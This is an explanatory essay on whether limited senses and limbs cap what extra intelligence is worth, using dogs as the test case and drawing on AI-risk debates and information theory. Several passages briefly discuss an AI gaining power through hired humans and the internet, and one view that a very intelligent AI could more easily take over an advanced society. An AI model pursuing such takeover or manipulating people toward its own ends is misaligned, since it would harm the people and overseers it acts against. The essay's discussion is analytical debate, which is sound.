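# Do limited senses and limbs limit what intelligence is worth? The case of dogs, other animals and AI

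## The claim, and why dogs are used to test it

Every mind, whether an animal's, a person's or a machine's, learns about the world through senses and changes it through limbs or other equipment. Several writers have concluded that a mind would gain little from becoming cleverer if its senses and limbs stayed the same, because they would limit what it could do. Dogs make a good test case because their noses and ears are better than a person's, but their mouths and paws are much worse than hands at handling objects. The test is to imagine a dog that became as clever as a person but kept its body, and to ask how much more it could do.

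The claim has no founding text and appears in scattered essays and forum threads. The plainest statement of it about dogs comes from a thread on the Straight Dope message board, *If We Could Make Dogs As Smart As Humans, Should We?* Posters there were discussing the ethics of raising dogs to human intelligence, not AI. Three of them assumed that the dog's body would be the obstacle. One thought that such a dog would still be at a disadvantage to people in many ways, that lacking opposable digits would be a serious setback by itself, and that the dog would now be clever enough to resent it. Another thought it cruel to make an animal bright and self-aware but leave it unable to do anything with its mind. The third would support the change only if the dogs also got longer lives and either hands or machinery that made hands unnecessary.

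### The argument in four steps

Set out in full, the reasoning behind such remarks runs as follows:

1. A mind affects the world only through its channels.
2. Those channels are finite.
3. The present mind already uses them nearly as well as any mind could.
4. So more intelligence, with the same channels, adds little.

An input channel, or sensor, is anything through which a mind receives information, such as a nose, an eye or a text prompt. An output channel, or actuator, is anything through which a mind changes the world, such as a jaw, a bark or a line of text. A channel's bandwidth is how many bits of information it can carry per second. If all a dog can do is choose once a second whether to bark, it sends at most one bit per second.

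Hardly anyone disputes that minds work through finite channels, such as senses and limbs. Even *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay that imagines a superintelligence with as much memory and computing power as one likes, assumes it must obey the laws of physics. But finite channels can still allow a great deal. A beginner at the piano, for example, is rarely held back by having only 88 keys.

Let V(I, C) be how fully an agent achieves its goals with intelligence I and channels C, and let M(C) be the ceiling, the best result any mind could get through those channels. If intelligence rises from I to I′ while the channels stay the same, the return to intelligence is V(I′, C) − V(I, C). No mind can beat the ceiling, so this return is at most M(C) − V(I, C). If that gap is small, more intelligence can add only a little, but if it is large, the fact that the channels are finite doesn't show whether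 the return is small. The argument therefore depends on the premise that the present mind already uses its channels nearly as well as possible, which one might call the saturation premise.

One reason to believe the claim about dogs is that natural selection shaped their brains along with their bodies. Brains use a lot of energy, so we would not expect a dog's body to be capable of much more than its brain uses it for. One side in *If We Could Make Dogs As Smart As Humans, Should We?* held roughly this view, arguing that dogs' intelligence evolved to suit their surroundings and that human reasoning would give them no advantage in their life as dogs.

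*In what sense are dogs special?* (Lea and Osthaus, 2018), a review of research on the dog's mind, notes that few modern dogs get their food as wolves do, although dogs keep the wolf's sequence of predatory actions. A mind shaped by selection for chasing down prey won't necessarily make the best use of the same body in new surroundings, such as a city flat.

The essayist Trevor Klee wrote in 2025 that his dog Jasper, a cross between a labrador and a whippet, had still not worked out how to enter a room behind a curtain. Jasper stands outside and cries, though he could walk round the curtain or straight through it. He is only one dog, and dim even for a dog by Klee's account, but his case is enough to show that a dog can be physically able to do more than it does.

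A much older case is similar. The British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan watched his terrier Tony learn to open a gate by slow trial and error. An interviewee in Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Dogs are More Like Humans Than Wolves* says Tony could have learned the trick almost immediately if Morgan had shown it to him. Nobody tested this on Tony, so the remark is an inference from later work with other dogs. Still, Tony was physically able to open the gate from the start. He didn't know how, and a cleverer dog might have worked it out sooner without a teacher.

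### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that a body limits a mind may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The weakest claim is that limited senses and limbs put some ceiling on what intelligence is worth. This is almost certainly true, because an animal can only perceive and do so much with the body it has. For example, even a very intelligent dog could not thread a needle with its forepaws.

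A stronger claim is that the ceiling is close. In noughts and crosses, for example, a careful child can learn never to lose, and after that more intelligence doesn't improve the result against a careful opponent. Whether most of life resembles noughts and crosses is a separate question. *The Power of Intelligence* questions the common assumption that there is ample room above human ability, but allows that it would be a little suspicious if people happened to be near the top. Anyone who says that the dog's ceiling is close likewise needs to explain why the dog's mind would have stopped just short of it.

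The remaining claim is that senses and limbs, not intelligence, are the binding limits on performance now. A limit is binding if relaxing it alone would raise performance. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, described the general idea in economic terms in an essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024). In his example, an air force needs planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, more pilots hardly help. Amodei proposed asking in the same way how much being smarter helps with a given task, and which other factors become the limit when intelligence is very high. The economist Jones later used the passage as the epigraph to a paper on AI.

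A claim about binding limits need not mention a ceiling. The 2011 forum post *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* suggests that a rational agent might do better to spend its resources on more efficient sensors than on more intelligence. This could be true even of an agent far below its ceiling, if each gain in intelligence took many resources and brought little benefit. It could also be true one year and false the next, because the binding limit can change. An air force that is short of planes, for example, will run short of pilots once it buys enough planes.

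### Intelligence, power and borrowed hands

Intelligence here means the cognitive ability to learn, predict, plan and choose well, apart from the body and tools that carry out the choice. Power is the ability to achieve goals, and it depends on intelligence, body, tools and helpers. Jasper, for example, has little intelligence by human standards but a fair amount of power, thanks to his owner. By Klee's account, he cannot use a tap, open his food container, turn a doorknob or switch on a heater, and he has no idea how any of these things work. He still eats, drinks, keeps warm and gets taken to swim in the river.

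Klee concludes that if Jasper became smarter, faster or stronger, his ability to take part in the human world would not change at all. Jasper's own day contradicts part of this claim. More intelligence may well not help him at the tap, because understanding plumbing does not give a dog the grip to turn a handle, but it would help him a lot, and immediately, at the curtain. The benefit of intelligence varies from task to task even for the same animal with the same body, so a general conclusion about dogs has to average over many tasks, including some that no one has thought to try.

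A cleverer dog could also get somebody else to turn the tap. This would be channel extension, which means gaining new ways to sense or act by using an object, a machine or another agent. Dogs already do this when they fetch their owners to a closed door. The dog hero of Olaf Stapledon's novel *Sirius* (1944, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Stapledon, Olaf*) does it too, treating the hands of the girl he grows up with almost as if they belonged to them both (Distributed Proofreaders Canada text, 2019). The best-known form of channel extension is tool use, which means manipulating an external object to affect another object, another animal or oneself, though researchers disagree about the details.

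Channel extension means that the four steps need a further assumption, that a cleverer animal could not recruit much more help than the present one does. The conclusion refers to "the same channels", but a cleverer agent may not keep the same channels. If the owner who turns the tap is part of the outside world, the dog's channels are still only its voice, posture and jaws. But the best result obtainable through them then includes everything a very shrewd dog could induce people to do. Ordinary dogs are nowhere near that, so the saturation premise fails. If the owner's hands instead count as the dog's channel, the ceiling is lower for a dog without such help, but cleverness can raise it.

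In the message board discussion *If We Could Make Dogs As Smart As Humans, Should We?*, one poster doubted that clever dogs could compete with people, and another asked whether the dogs would not have human allies. The reply was that the partners with thumbs would do the real work, so the dogs would depend on them for technology and could be equals only if people chose to humour them. This is a strong argument that the dogs would have less rank and independence, but a weaker one that they would achieve less, since they could still get what they wanted through their allies.

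### What a dog has to work with

A dog's channels, with some approximate figures:

- Smell. Trained dogs can detect amyl acetate, a chemical that smells of bananas, at one or two parts per trillion of air.
- Hearing. Dogs hear tones up to about 45,000 hertz. People stop at about 20,000.
- Sight. Dogs have two types of colour-sensing cone cell where people have three, so they see colours, but fewer of them. Their acuity is around 20/75, which means that a dog must come within 20 feet to make out detail that a person with normal sight can see from 75.
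- Jaws. These are the dog's main gripping tool. They carry, pull, tear and hold, one object at a time, and a dog with its mouth full can hardly bark.
- Forepaws. They dig, scratch, press and pin things to the ground. Without an opposable digit, a single paw cannot pick up a cup or turn a key.
- Voice. Barks, growls, whines and howls carry well and express a good deal, but a dog cannot form words.
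- Posture, gaze and scent. A dog can stare at a person and then at a door. It can also leave scent marks, which other dogs read far better than people do.

Dogs take in plenty of information, apart from fine visual detail, but have difficulty acting on it. If a clever dog's body does limit what it can do, the most likely limits are its forepaws and voice. A keener nose would not help it turn a doorknob, and neither, as Klee says, would more speed or strength. Any fair test of the claim therefore has to improve the particular sense or means of acting that the task requires.

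A dog can equally well illustrate a limit of the mind. David Wolpert, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, observes that a dog probably cannot comprehend that the can holding its food began as rock. Wolpert is interested in what humans may be unable to comprehend. The dog's paws do not matter to his example, because a dog with hands would still not suspect where the can came from.

### Two tests

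Two comparisons can help show whether intelligence or the channels are the limiting factor. The intelligence test varies intelligence while keeping the channels the same. The channel test widens the channels without changing intelligence, for instance by adding a handle that jaws can pull, a willing helper, or a soundboard (a set of buttons that each play a recorded word when pressed).

If senses and limbs are the limiting factor, cleverer dogs should be no better than duller ones at getting what they want, and better senses or limbs should help a great deal. If intelligence is the limiting factor, cleverer dogs should do much better with the bodies they already have, and new equipment should do little for a dog that cannot work out what it is for.

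Two less clear-cut outcomes are possible. Extra intelligence might help on its own, and so might better senses and limbs, which would mean that both limits matter to some degree. Or neither might help alone while the two together help a lot, just as an air force with exactly as many pilots as planes needs more of both to fly more planes at once. Natural selection could have left dogs in roughly this position. An experiment that changed only one factor would then show no benefit and make the other factor look like the whole explanation.

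Dogs can be used to test the claim only if they differ in intelligence, and they do. According to Scientific American, the psychologists Rosalind Arden and Mark Adams found that a dog that excels on one cognitive test tends to do well on others, as people do. But the differences among dogs are tiny compared with the difference between a dog and a person. If a clever dog gets no more out of life than its duller littermate, that is only weak evidence that a dog with a human mind would get no more either.

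Comparing dogs with other species covers a wider range of minds, but the results are harder to interpret because bodies vary along with brains. Lea and Osthaus warn that a cognitive difference between species means little until researchers have ruled out differences in senses, movement and motivation, and that upbringing can also distort the results. They recommend relying on problems that researchers have posed in several different ways. They conclude that the dog's mind is about what one would expect of a carnivoran (a member of the order that includes cats, bears and wolves) that descends from social hunters and lives as a domestic animal. This makes the dog a more useful test case, because an exceptional mind would be a poor guide to other animals.

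Forum versions of the question often change both intelligence and the ability to communicate at once. *How would humans treat dogs that are more intelligent than humans* imagines dogs that are much cleverer than people, can speak, and fail to rule only because they have no thumbs. The one answer predicts that sufficiently clever dogs would control people anyway, perhaps without the people noticing. That may be right, but these dogs have also gained speech, which is a very good output channel, so their success would not show what intelligence alone had done.

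It also matters which dogs take part. Lea and Osthaus cite estimates of 400 million to 1.2 billion dogs in the world, most of them village dogs that live loosely alongside people and partly scavenge for food. Nearly all experiments use the minority that live as companions or workers, and people meet almost all of those dogs' needs. For much of the day, they have a person nearby to help and a closed door in their way. Village dogs encounter fewer doors, and people are less willing to help them, so the balance between the two limits could be quite different.

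## Thought experiments about clever minds in limited bodies

Nobody can give a dog a human mind and watch what it does, so writers have argued the question by imagining cases. Most of these come from disputes over whether an AI could become far more powerful than people, though one is about twenty poodles. The writers often have different obstacles in mind. Limited senses and limbs may hold a mind back, but so may surroundings with nothing useful in them, other agents that resist it, or slow natural processes that nobody can speed up. Only the first of these obstacles supports the claim that a limited body leaves little for extra intelligence to do.

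### A human brain in an octopus

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning software Keras, asked in *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) what would happen if somebody put a newly made human brain into an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea. He was arguing against the idea that an AI could start a runaway process by designing a better AI, which would design a better one still. He pointed out that a human brain has built-in expectations about its body, such as hands that grab and eyes in a moving head. An octopus presumably has its own, suited to eight arms and life in the sea. So he thought that a human baby's brain would most likely fail to control the octopus's body and soon die.

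He concluded from this that if intelligence depends on particular senses, limbs and surroundings, nobody can raise it at will by improving the brain alone, just as speeding up the conveyor belt doesn't increase a factory's output.

The octopus story is a poor test of that conclusion because it changes how well the brain fits the body without changing how clever the brain is. A dog that became as clever as a person would presumably keep the reflexes that let it run and chew. An octopus's own brain can also keep the same body alive. If a human brain could not, the difference would come from what each brain could do with the arms and eyes, since those would be the same in both cases.

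In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, compared the brain's expectations about its body to a rule for predicting coin flips. The rule might keep the probability of heads fixed at 0.73, or it might start at 0.73 and adjust after each flip. Laplace's rule of succession adjusts by putting the probability of heads on the next flip at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. Suppose the counts start at 72 heads and 26 tails before any real flips, so that the first estimate is 73/100, or 0.73. If the coin actually lands heads 7% of the time, a thousand flips with about 70 heads bring the estimate down to 143/1,100, or 0.13, and further flips bring it closer to 0.07.

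A brain with fixed expectations would never master an octopus's arms, while one that could revise its expectations would start badly and improve. Yudkowsky said only evidence could show which description fits the human motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, but he doubted that the answer mattered much. People learn to drive cars and fly planes, although evolution didn't prepare them for either, and he expected they could also learn to control an octopus-like robot from a console. He didn't see why it would matter if an AI needed three days to learn to use an octopus's body.

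However, people at a console have advantages that the baby lacks. They keep their own hands and eyes, and no predators threaten them while they practise. Engineers also design cars and planes to suit human hands and feet. Yudkowsky's examples therefore do little to weaken Chollet's prediction about the baby. But they count against Chollet's general conclusion, because drivers and pilots have learned to operate equipment that their brains did not evolve to control.

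In a forum thread about Chollet's essay, *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, one reader mentioned experiments in which gene therapy on monkeys' eyes let them see an extra colour, even after the animals had developed. The reader also noted that people can learn to sense compass directions with added sensors, but had no example of a person or ape coping with eight legs. These examples are better evidence about new senses than about new limbs.

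Another reader objected that, by Chollet's logic, a faster processor could not speed up a computer unless the keyboard and mouse were upgraded too. The objection is fair for jobs limited mainly by the processor, such as rendering a film, but not for typing a letter, where the processor sits idle between keystrokes.

### Twenty poodles and a Turing machine

One might expect a mind with very narrow channels to be incapable of much thought. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997), in *Genius dogs*, a message to a mailing list, described a way round this, half in jest. It relies on the Turing machine, an imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, according to a fixed set of rules. A suitable Turing machine can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can, if it has enough tape and time. The rules are so simple that a person could follow them with scrap paper,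 and Bostrom thought that dogs could too. His recipe runs roughly as follows:

1. Spend a few months teaching twenty poodles the basic operations. Coloured lights give them the input, and they answer by pushing with a paw.
2. Upload the dogs' brains, which means copying them into a simulation on an immensely powerful computer.
3. Show the simulated dogs the tape by stimulating their simulated optic nerves, and read their answers from their motor nerves. The tape also carries the instructions, so the dogs need not remember them.
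4. Take the answer that most of the dogs give. Any dog that disagrees gets a simulated electric shock.
5. Use the whole arrangement to run a program for general intelligence, or a simulation of a human genius's brain.

Bostrom wanted twenty dogs because a bored dog makes mistakes, but twenty dogs are unlikely to get bored at the same moment. As a rough calculation, suppose each dog has two possible answers and gives the wrong one a tenth of the time, independently of the others. Then half or more of the twenty will be wrong on about seven steps in a million. That is a much lower error rate than one dog's, but a long program would need even more dogs.

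The design shows that narrow channels limit how fast a system can compute, but not what it can compute. A light with eight possible colours carries only three bits, and a choice between two pedals carries one, but enough such steps can add up to any computation. At one step a second, a live dog would need almost 32 years to complete a billion steps, which is why the uploading matters. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued similarly in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017) that all computers are equivalent only if one ignores time and memory, and that in real life a difference in time can be a matter of life and death.

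Yudkowsky (1997) replied to Bostrom in *Re: Genius dogs* that the program would be superintelligent and the dogs would not. He thought Bostrom had made a mistake like that of John Searle, the philosopher who imagined a person answering questions in Chinese by following written rules without understanding the language. In Yudkowsky's view, it makes no difference whether a human, a dog or a robot carries out the steps. He also thought the dispute was partly about words, like the puzzle about whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody can hear it.

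If he is right, no poodle in the experiment becomes any cleverer, so the experiment doesn't show what a dog would gain from more intelligence. Its narrow channels, the lights and paws, also connect the parts of a computer to one another, as wires do. The genius that runs on the poodles still needs some way to affect the world outside, and a dog's paws would be as bad at threading a needle for it as they are for the dog.

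### Lions, tools and a head without limbs

In *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”*, the writer Magnus Vinding imagined a competent head on a body without arms or legs, facing lions. The head could not run away and could only think of useful equipment it would have liked to have.

Vinding was responding to *Tool use and intelligence*, a 2017 conversation between the researchers Lukas Gloor and Tobias Baumann. It began with the claim that intelligence is the only advantage people have over lions. Baumann disagreed and credited weapons and other tools, which people had developed over thousands of years of cultural evolution. He said that a lone human without technology rules the Earth no more than a lion does.

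Gloor replied that a lion could not have used the tools anyway. He agreed that tools matter enormously, but argued that this is because usable tools make intelligence more valuable. He said a lion would eat Einstein, but perhaps not a local hunter with experience of lions. A superintelligence in the Stone Age would probably run out of electricity before it achieved anything. Today it would have a much better chance, and in a hundred years perhaps an even better one.

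Adding the surroundings, E, to the earlier notation makes the return to intelligence V(I′, C, E) − V(I, C, E). Gloor expects this return to grow as E contains more things that a clever agent can use, even if the agent's channels, C, stay the same. He suggested that intelligence is most useful in surroundings that are varied, follow regular laws, supply plenty of data, and still have a lot left to discover. It also helps if others have already shaped the surroundings for purposes like the agent's own. A modern kitchen has more of these features than a bare hillside, so by this reasoning a clever dog would gain more from its cleverness in the kitchen.

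Part of the disagreement is only about words. Gloor sometimes used "intelligence" for the ability to achieve goals, while Baumann preferred to call that "power" and to keep "intelligence" for innate cognitive ability. Baumann thought their difference was mostly semantic, and Gloor allowed that it might be. Vinding's view that cognition is itself one tool among many doesn't settle much, because one can call a brain a tool and still ask how much more its owner would achieve with a better one.

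They disagree, however, about whether lions mainly lack brains or anyone to make things for them. Baumann thought the lion had simply been unlucky, since nobody had worked to make it more powerful. He thought a world full of tools for lions, or at least for chimpanzees or elephants, was physically possible but not plausible. Vinding suggested that lions in strong armour might have killed many people. Gloor answered that the purpose of cognitive ability is to make the most of tools, and that chimpanzees would not get very far even in a society that did everything it could to make them capable.

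Whether a tool helps an animal that doesn't understand it depends on the tool. Armour would protect a lion that had no idea what it was wearing, but a map would be useless to it. People can learn a good deal about which tools animals can use by giving them equipment that suits their bodies and seeing what they do with it. Arguing about the word "intelligence" can't replace these tests.

Gloor and Vinding also differ over what happens as technology advances. Gloor expected a very intelligent AI to find it easier to take over a more advanced society, because it would have more tools available. Vinding replied that everyone else would be more capable too, that the AI would have more technology to master, and that people might have learned more about the risks. Gloor had noticed something similar in poker, where the best players now beat average ones by less than they used to, because good teaching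 and software have spread. Better surroundings can raise what a clever agent achieves without raising its lead over its rivals. The lead matters more than the achievement for an AI that wants to take over, but the reverse is true for a dog that wants food.

Vinding's deeper objection was that cognitive abilities do not lie on a single scale. A mathematical genius may be socially inept, and chimpanzees outdo people at some mental tasks. Kelly agrees, and gives the example of a squirrel that remembers for years where it put several thousand acorns. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophical paper, points out that talk of exponential growth in intelligence assumes that intelligences can be ranked. The formula above relies on the same assumption because it treats I as a single number. One can fix this by considering one ability at a time, and the answers may well differ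 between abilities. A dog with a squirrel's memory would find more buried bones, but it might be no better at opening doors.

Vinding's limbless head shows only that a mind needs some way to act. The head would be less helpless if it could speak and someone friendly could hear it. Stapledon's novel *Sirius* explores an intermediate case, a sheepdog with a human mind. *Sirius by Olaf Stapledon* (Van Dover, 2019) describes the dog and the girl as equally intelligent. Her clearest advantage over him is her hands, while he has the better nose. He learns to speak English with a strong canine accent, and even to write with specially designed gloves. He could hardly have made the gloves with his paws alone, but he would have had no use for them without a human mind.

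### Getting a cat into a carrier

In *Superintelligence*, a talk on his website Idle Words, Maciej Cegłowski (2016) gave an example much like the head with a voice. Suppose the physicist Stephen Hawking, who could not move his limbs, wants to get his cat into a cat carrier. He could spend his whole career studying how cats behave, and the cat could still refuse. Cegłowski, a web developer who thought that fears of superintelligence were overblown, used the example to warn against expecting too much of an AI, which at first would have no body and would have to talk to people to get what it wanted.

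MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) answered that an AI could hire someone to deal with the cat, as anyone else might. An internet connection is enough to trade shares, send emails and recruit staff. The reply is persuasive because the example assumes, without saying so, that Hawking has no help. His body limited him severely, but an assistant could probably have put the cat in the carrier if he had asked.

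A clever dog is in a weaker position than Hawking because it has no words. MIRI pointed out that humans are easier to persuade than cats, partly because humans act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning. A dog that can only bark and stare can't explain such reasoning to anyone, though it can still ask someone to open a door.

Cegłowski thought the example was stronger with Einstein in place of Hawking. He said that Einstein was a burly man, but if the cat resisted, he would have to use brute force, and his intelligence would not help. MIRI answered that Einstein could instead train the cat by rewarding it step by step, if he had time. That seems right, and it changes what the example shows. Einstein had good hands, so his trouble came from a fast, unwilling cat and perhaps from a lack of time. Intelligence can be useless for a task with a short deadline even if it would help a great deal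 given a month.

Cegłowski's emu example has the same problem on a larger scale. In his telling, Australia sent soldiers with machine guns mounted on trucks to kill emus in the 1930s, and the birds won by scattering into the landscape. This shows that an opponent can defeat a cleverer side, at least for a while. It hardly shows that a poor body wastes a good mind, because the soldiers had much better equipment than the emus as well as better brains.

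MIRI replied that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent and adaptable side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control, though rats are still plentiful. But these methods took many people a long time to develop, and most rat-catchers have invented none of them. Baumann could reasonably claim the example as evidence for the role of tools and culture.

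### Slow cells and late shipments

A very different argument is that the world is too slow for intelligence to make a sudden difference. In *Thinkism*, a 2008 piece in The Technium, Kelly gave that name to the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argued that no mind could work out how cells age just by reading all the existing research and thinking about it. Someone has to do experiments, and those on living cells may take months or years. He added that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a collider, the huge machine that smashes particles together.

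Kelly accepted that a superhuman AI would speed up science and could test some ideas on simulated cells. But he argued that a simulation runs faster than a real cell only because it leaves something out, so somebody must still check the results against real cells. When Kelly later republished *Thinkism*, a reader objected that experimenting on a good enough model of the world is itself a kind of thinking, but conceded that a model would not cover everything.

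One forum writer argued similarly that the next advance in physics might have to wait for a shipment of the metal niobium, which no amount of intelligence could make arrive at once. The writer added that Bronze Age people could not make steel because they had no way to reach the right temperature or mine the iron, and that a few geniuses would not have changed that quickly. A commenter replied that an agent able to consider more strategies would be more likely to find a faster way to get niobium.

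The benefit of faster thinking depends on how much of the work is waiting. If a fraction w of the time is spent on things that faster thinking cannot speed up, and thinking becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes 1/(w + (1 − w)/s) times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If nine-tenths of a project is waiting, even infinitely fast thinking saves only a tenth of the time. Yudkowsky guessed that AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster might make progress only 50 times faster, because they would still have to wait for computers. By the formula, this would mean that they now spend about 2% of their time waiting. Kelly was thinking mainly of biology, where waiting could take up a far larger share of the time, so both may be right about their own examples.

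The formula covers only faster thinking, but a better mind might also need fewer experiments. Suppose a biologist's project takes forty three-month experiments, run one after another, for a total of ten years. A biologist who chose experiments well enough to need only ten would finish in two and a half years, even with cells growing at the same rate.

Most of this has little to do with the agent's own body. If the agent had perfect senses and hands, the cells would still age at the same rate, and a dog that had hands and wanted more rabbits would still have to wait for the rabbits to breed. The collider is different because it is a kind of sensor, and physicists without one lack a way to observe the world. It is also slow and expensive to build. A commenter discussing *Think Twice*, a reply to Kelly, thought colliders were the best current example of something that would hold back an otherwise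 accelerating civilisation. Kelly's cell example is therefore a reason to expect slow progress from any mind in any body, while his collider example gives some support to the claim about limited senses.

### How close the ceiling is

Chollet imagined a superhuman brain in a human body in the modern world, a case that closely matches the question about dogs. He predicted that it would probably achieve no more than a clever person does. His evidence was that people with exceptionally high IQs do not gain exceptional control over their circumstances or solve the biggest unsolved problems.

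Yudkowsky answered that all human brains are very similar, so the differences among them are poor evidence of what a much better brain could do. He pointed out that the cleverest chimpanzees do not build rockets, but people have walked on the Moon. He is right that a small range of minds is a poor guide to a large one, and the same applies to dogs. But as Vinding's list of human advantages shows, people also have more dexterous hands and better vocal cords than chimpanzees, so the Moon landings can't show what better brains would have done alone.

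Yudkowsky's other example, the board game Go, avoids this problem. The program AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go in three days, without any human games to learn from, and became far better than any person. It could act only as a human player does, by placing one stone at a time on a board with 361 points. Human masters must therefore have been playing well below the best possible level, even though generations of players had studied the game. But this result covers only one game, and other games leave less room for improvement. In noughts and crosses, a careful child can already play as well as possible.

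Kelly asked what evidence there was that human intelligence isn't already at the maximum. Cegłowski, who shared many of his doubts, saw no reason in principle to think that people were near the limit. He said the smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as a person or sixty thousand times as smart, and nobody knew how to find out. Even if we knew the limit on intelligence, we still wouldn't know how much a smarter mind could do with a particular body.

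Thought experiments can't measure how much more a body could do with a cleverer mind, because the person who invents the case also decides how it turns out. Chollet had to guess that the baby's brain would die in the octopus, and Bostrom included a program for general intelligence in his setup. Imagining a human mind in a dog's body can still suggest things for the dog to try, such as barking in code or pulling a lever with its teeth, but it can't show how many such tricks there are or how much more the dog would get done with them.

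## What theory says about finite senses and actions

Information theory and control theory set limits on what any mind can do with a given set of senses and limbs, however clever it is. Engineers worked out most of these results for telephones and machines, but the results also apply to dogs. The arithmetic of repeated choices suggests, however, that there is often a lot of room below these limits.

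### What thinking cannot add

Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question gives one bit of information when both answers are equally likely, so it takes two bits to say which of four equally likely cups hides a biscuit. The uncertainty about X, known as its entropy, is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability of each possibility. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average amount by which learning Y reduces the uncertainty about X.

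Let X be some fact about the world, Y what the senses pick up about it, and Z what the mind concludes from Y. If the mind has no other access to X, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

The data-processing inequality implies that thinking cannot add information about the world that the senses never supplied. If a biscuit is hidden under one of four cups and a dog has heard only that it is under one of the two on the left, the dog has one of the two bits of information it needs, and even the cleverest dog will pick the wrong cup half the time.

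*A theoretical framework for brain–computer interfaces* gives a similar example, in which a person selects one of four options and electrodes on the scalp record the brain's response. The choice contains 2 bits of information. Under the example's assumptions, the recording keeps about 1.25 bits, and no software could recover the other 0.75 from the recording alone.

Intelligence can still do a lot within the limit set by the inequality. A mind may get much less information out of Y than Y contains, as a novice does with an X-ray that a radiologist reads easily. A mind can also act to get a better Y, as the dog can by walking over and sniffing the cups.

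Choosing questions well can greatly reduce how many are needed, even when each answer is a single bit. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, point out that a player with twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify one item among 2²⁰, or about a million. A player who asked about one item after another would need about half a million questions on average. Both players get only yes-or-no answers, so the difference comes entirely from how they think.

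### Too few things to do

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), described a matching limit on action, which he called the law of requisite variety. Roughly, an agent needs as many different responses as there are different problems to correct.

A simple example is a dial with twelve positions, numbered 0 to 11, that starts at a random one. An agent can see the dial and wants it at 0, but can only turn it forward by 0, 4 or 8 clicks. It can reach 0 from position 4 or 8, but from position 5 it can reach only 1, 5 or 9. However intelligent the agent is, it can reduce the twelve possible positions to four at best.

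In general, suppose there are D possible problems and R possible responses, and that the same response to two different problems always gives different outcomes. Then at least D/R different outcomes remain. In bits, the uncertainty in the outcome is at least H(problem) − H(response). For the dial, this is log₂ 12 − log₂ 3 = 2 bits, which is equivalent to four equally likely positions.

The condition about responses matters because some actions deal with many problems at once. A dog can hide under the bed from thunder, fireworks or the vacuum cleaner, and hiding works about equally well for all three.

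Now suppose the agent can turn the dial by only 0 or 1 click at a time, but can keep turning. Eleven turns are enough to reach 0 from anywhere, even though the agent has two responses instead of three and a single turn leaves at least six possible positions. The agent that turns the dial by 4 or 8 clicks never gets any closer to 0 than it did with its first turn, however many turns it takes. A few crude actions can therefore achieve a great deal, but only if they combine to produce new results.

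One measure of this is empowerment, which *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) describes as an agent's capacity to influence the variety of future states of its environment. The paper gives the evolution of hands with opposable thumbs as an example of a large gain in empowerment. In bits, empowerment is the most information that an agent's choice of actions can carry into later states that the agent can perceive. The first dial gives an agent log₂ 3, about 1.6 bits, however long the agent has. The second gives only 1 bit after one turn, but log₂ 12, about 3.6 bits, after eleven.

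Christov-Moore and colleagues add that an agent looking far ahead generally acts differently from one that considers only the near future. A dog's body is also much less of a handicap over an hour than over a second, because in an hour the dog can fetch somebody. Empowerment describes what an animal's body and surroundings would allow if it made the best possible choices, so an animal can have a lot of empowerment and use it poorly.

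### What a bit of sensing buys

Sensing and acting together have a limit of their own. In 2000 Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compared a controller that acts without looking, which engineers call open-loop control, with one that looks first, which they call closed-loop or feedback control. They measured success by how far the controller reduces the entropy of the thing it controls. Their bound is

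ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C),

where ΔH_closed is the reduction with feedback, ΔH_open is the greatest reduction possible without it, and I(X; C) is the information that the controller C has gathered about the system's state X. So each bit that the controller senses buys at most one bit of extra control.

In their simplest example, a controller can either flip a two-state system or leave it alone, like a person with a lamp on a pull cord. If the lamp is equally likely to be on or off and the person can't see it, pulling the cord leaves its state just as uncertain. Looking once gives the person one bit of information, which is enough to make sure the lamp ends up off every time. With a separate "off" button, the person wouldn't need to look, because the button leaves the lamp off whichever state it started in.

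In a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd sort actions this way. Some, like the pull cord, send each state to a different state and leave the uncertainty unchanged. Others, like the "off" button, send many states to one and reduce it. An imprecise action can send one state to many and increase the uncertainty, as when a dog pushes a cup with its nose and the cup rolls in an unpredictable direction.

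A clever agent can get by with less sensing by choosing actions that lead to the same place from many starting points. A dog that wants to leave a field in thick fog can walk until it bumps into the fence, then follow the fence to the gate. It hardly needs to see, and it doesn't need to know where it started.

The bound counts bits regardless of how useful they are. One bit about whether the gate is locked is more useful to a dog than several bits about the pattern of rust on it. Touchette and Lloyd also acknowledge that control takes more than low entropy, since a lamp that is reliably on is no use to somebody who wants to sleep. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), later researchers, including Delvenne and Sandberg, have extended the analysis to broader measures of success.

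### Chaos

Some systems are hard for any mind to predict because they are chaotic, which means small uncertainties about them grow exponentially. Weather forecasts, for example, are fairly good for a few days, but after ten days or so a detailed simulation may do worse than a guess based on the local climate.

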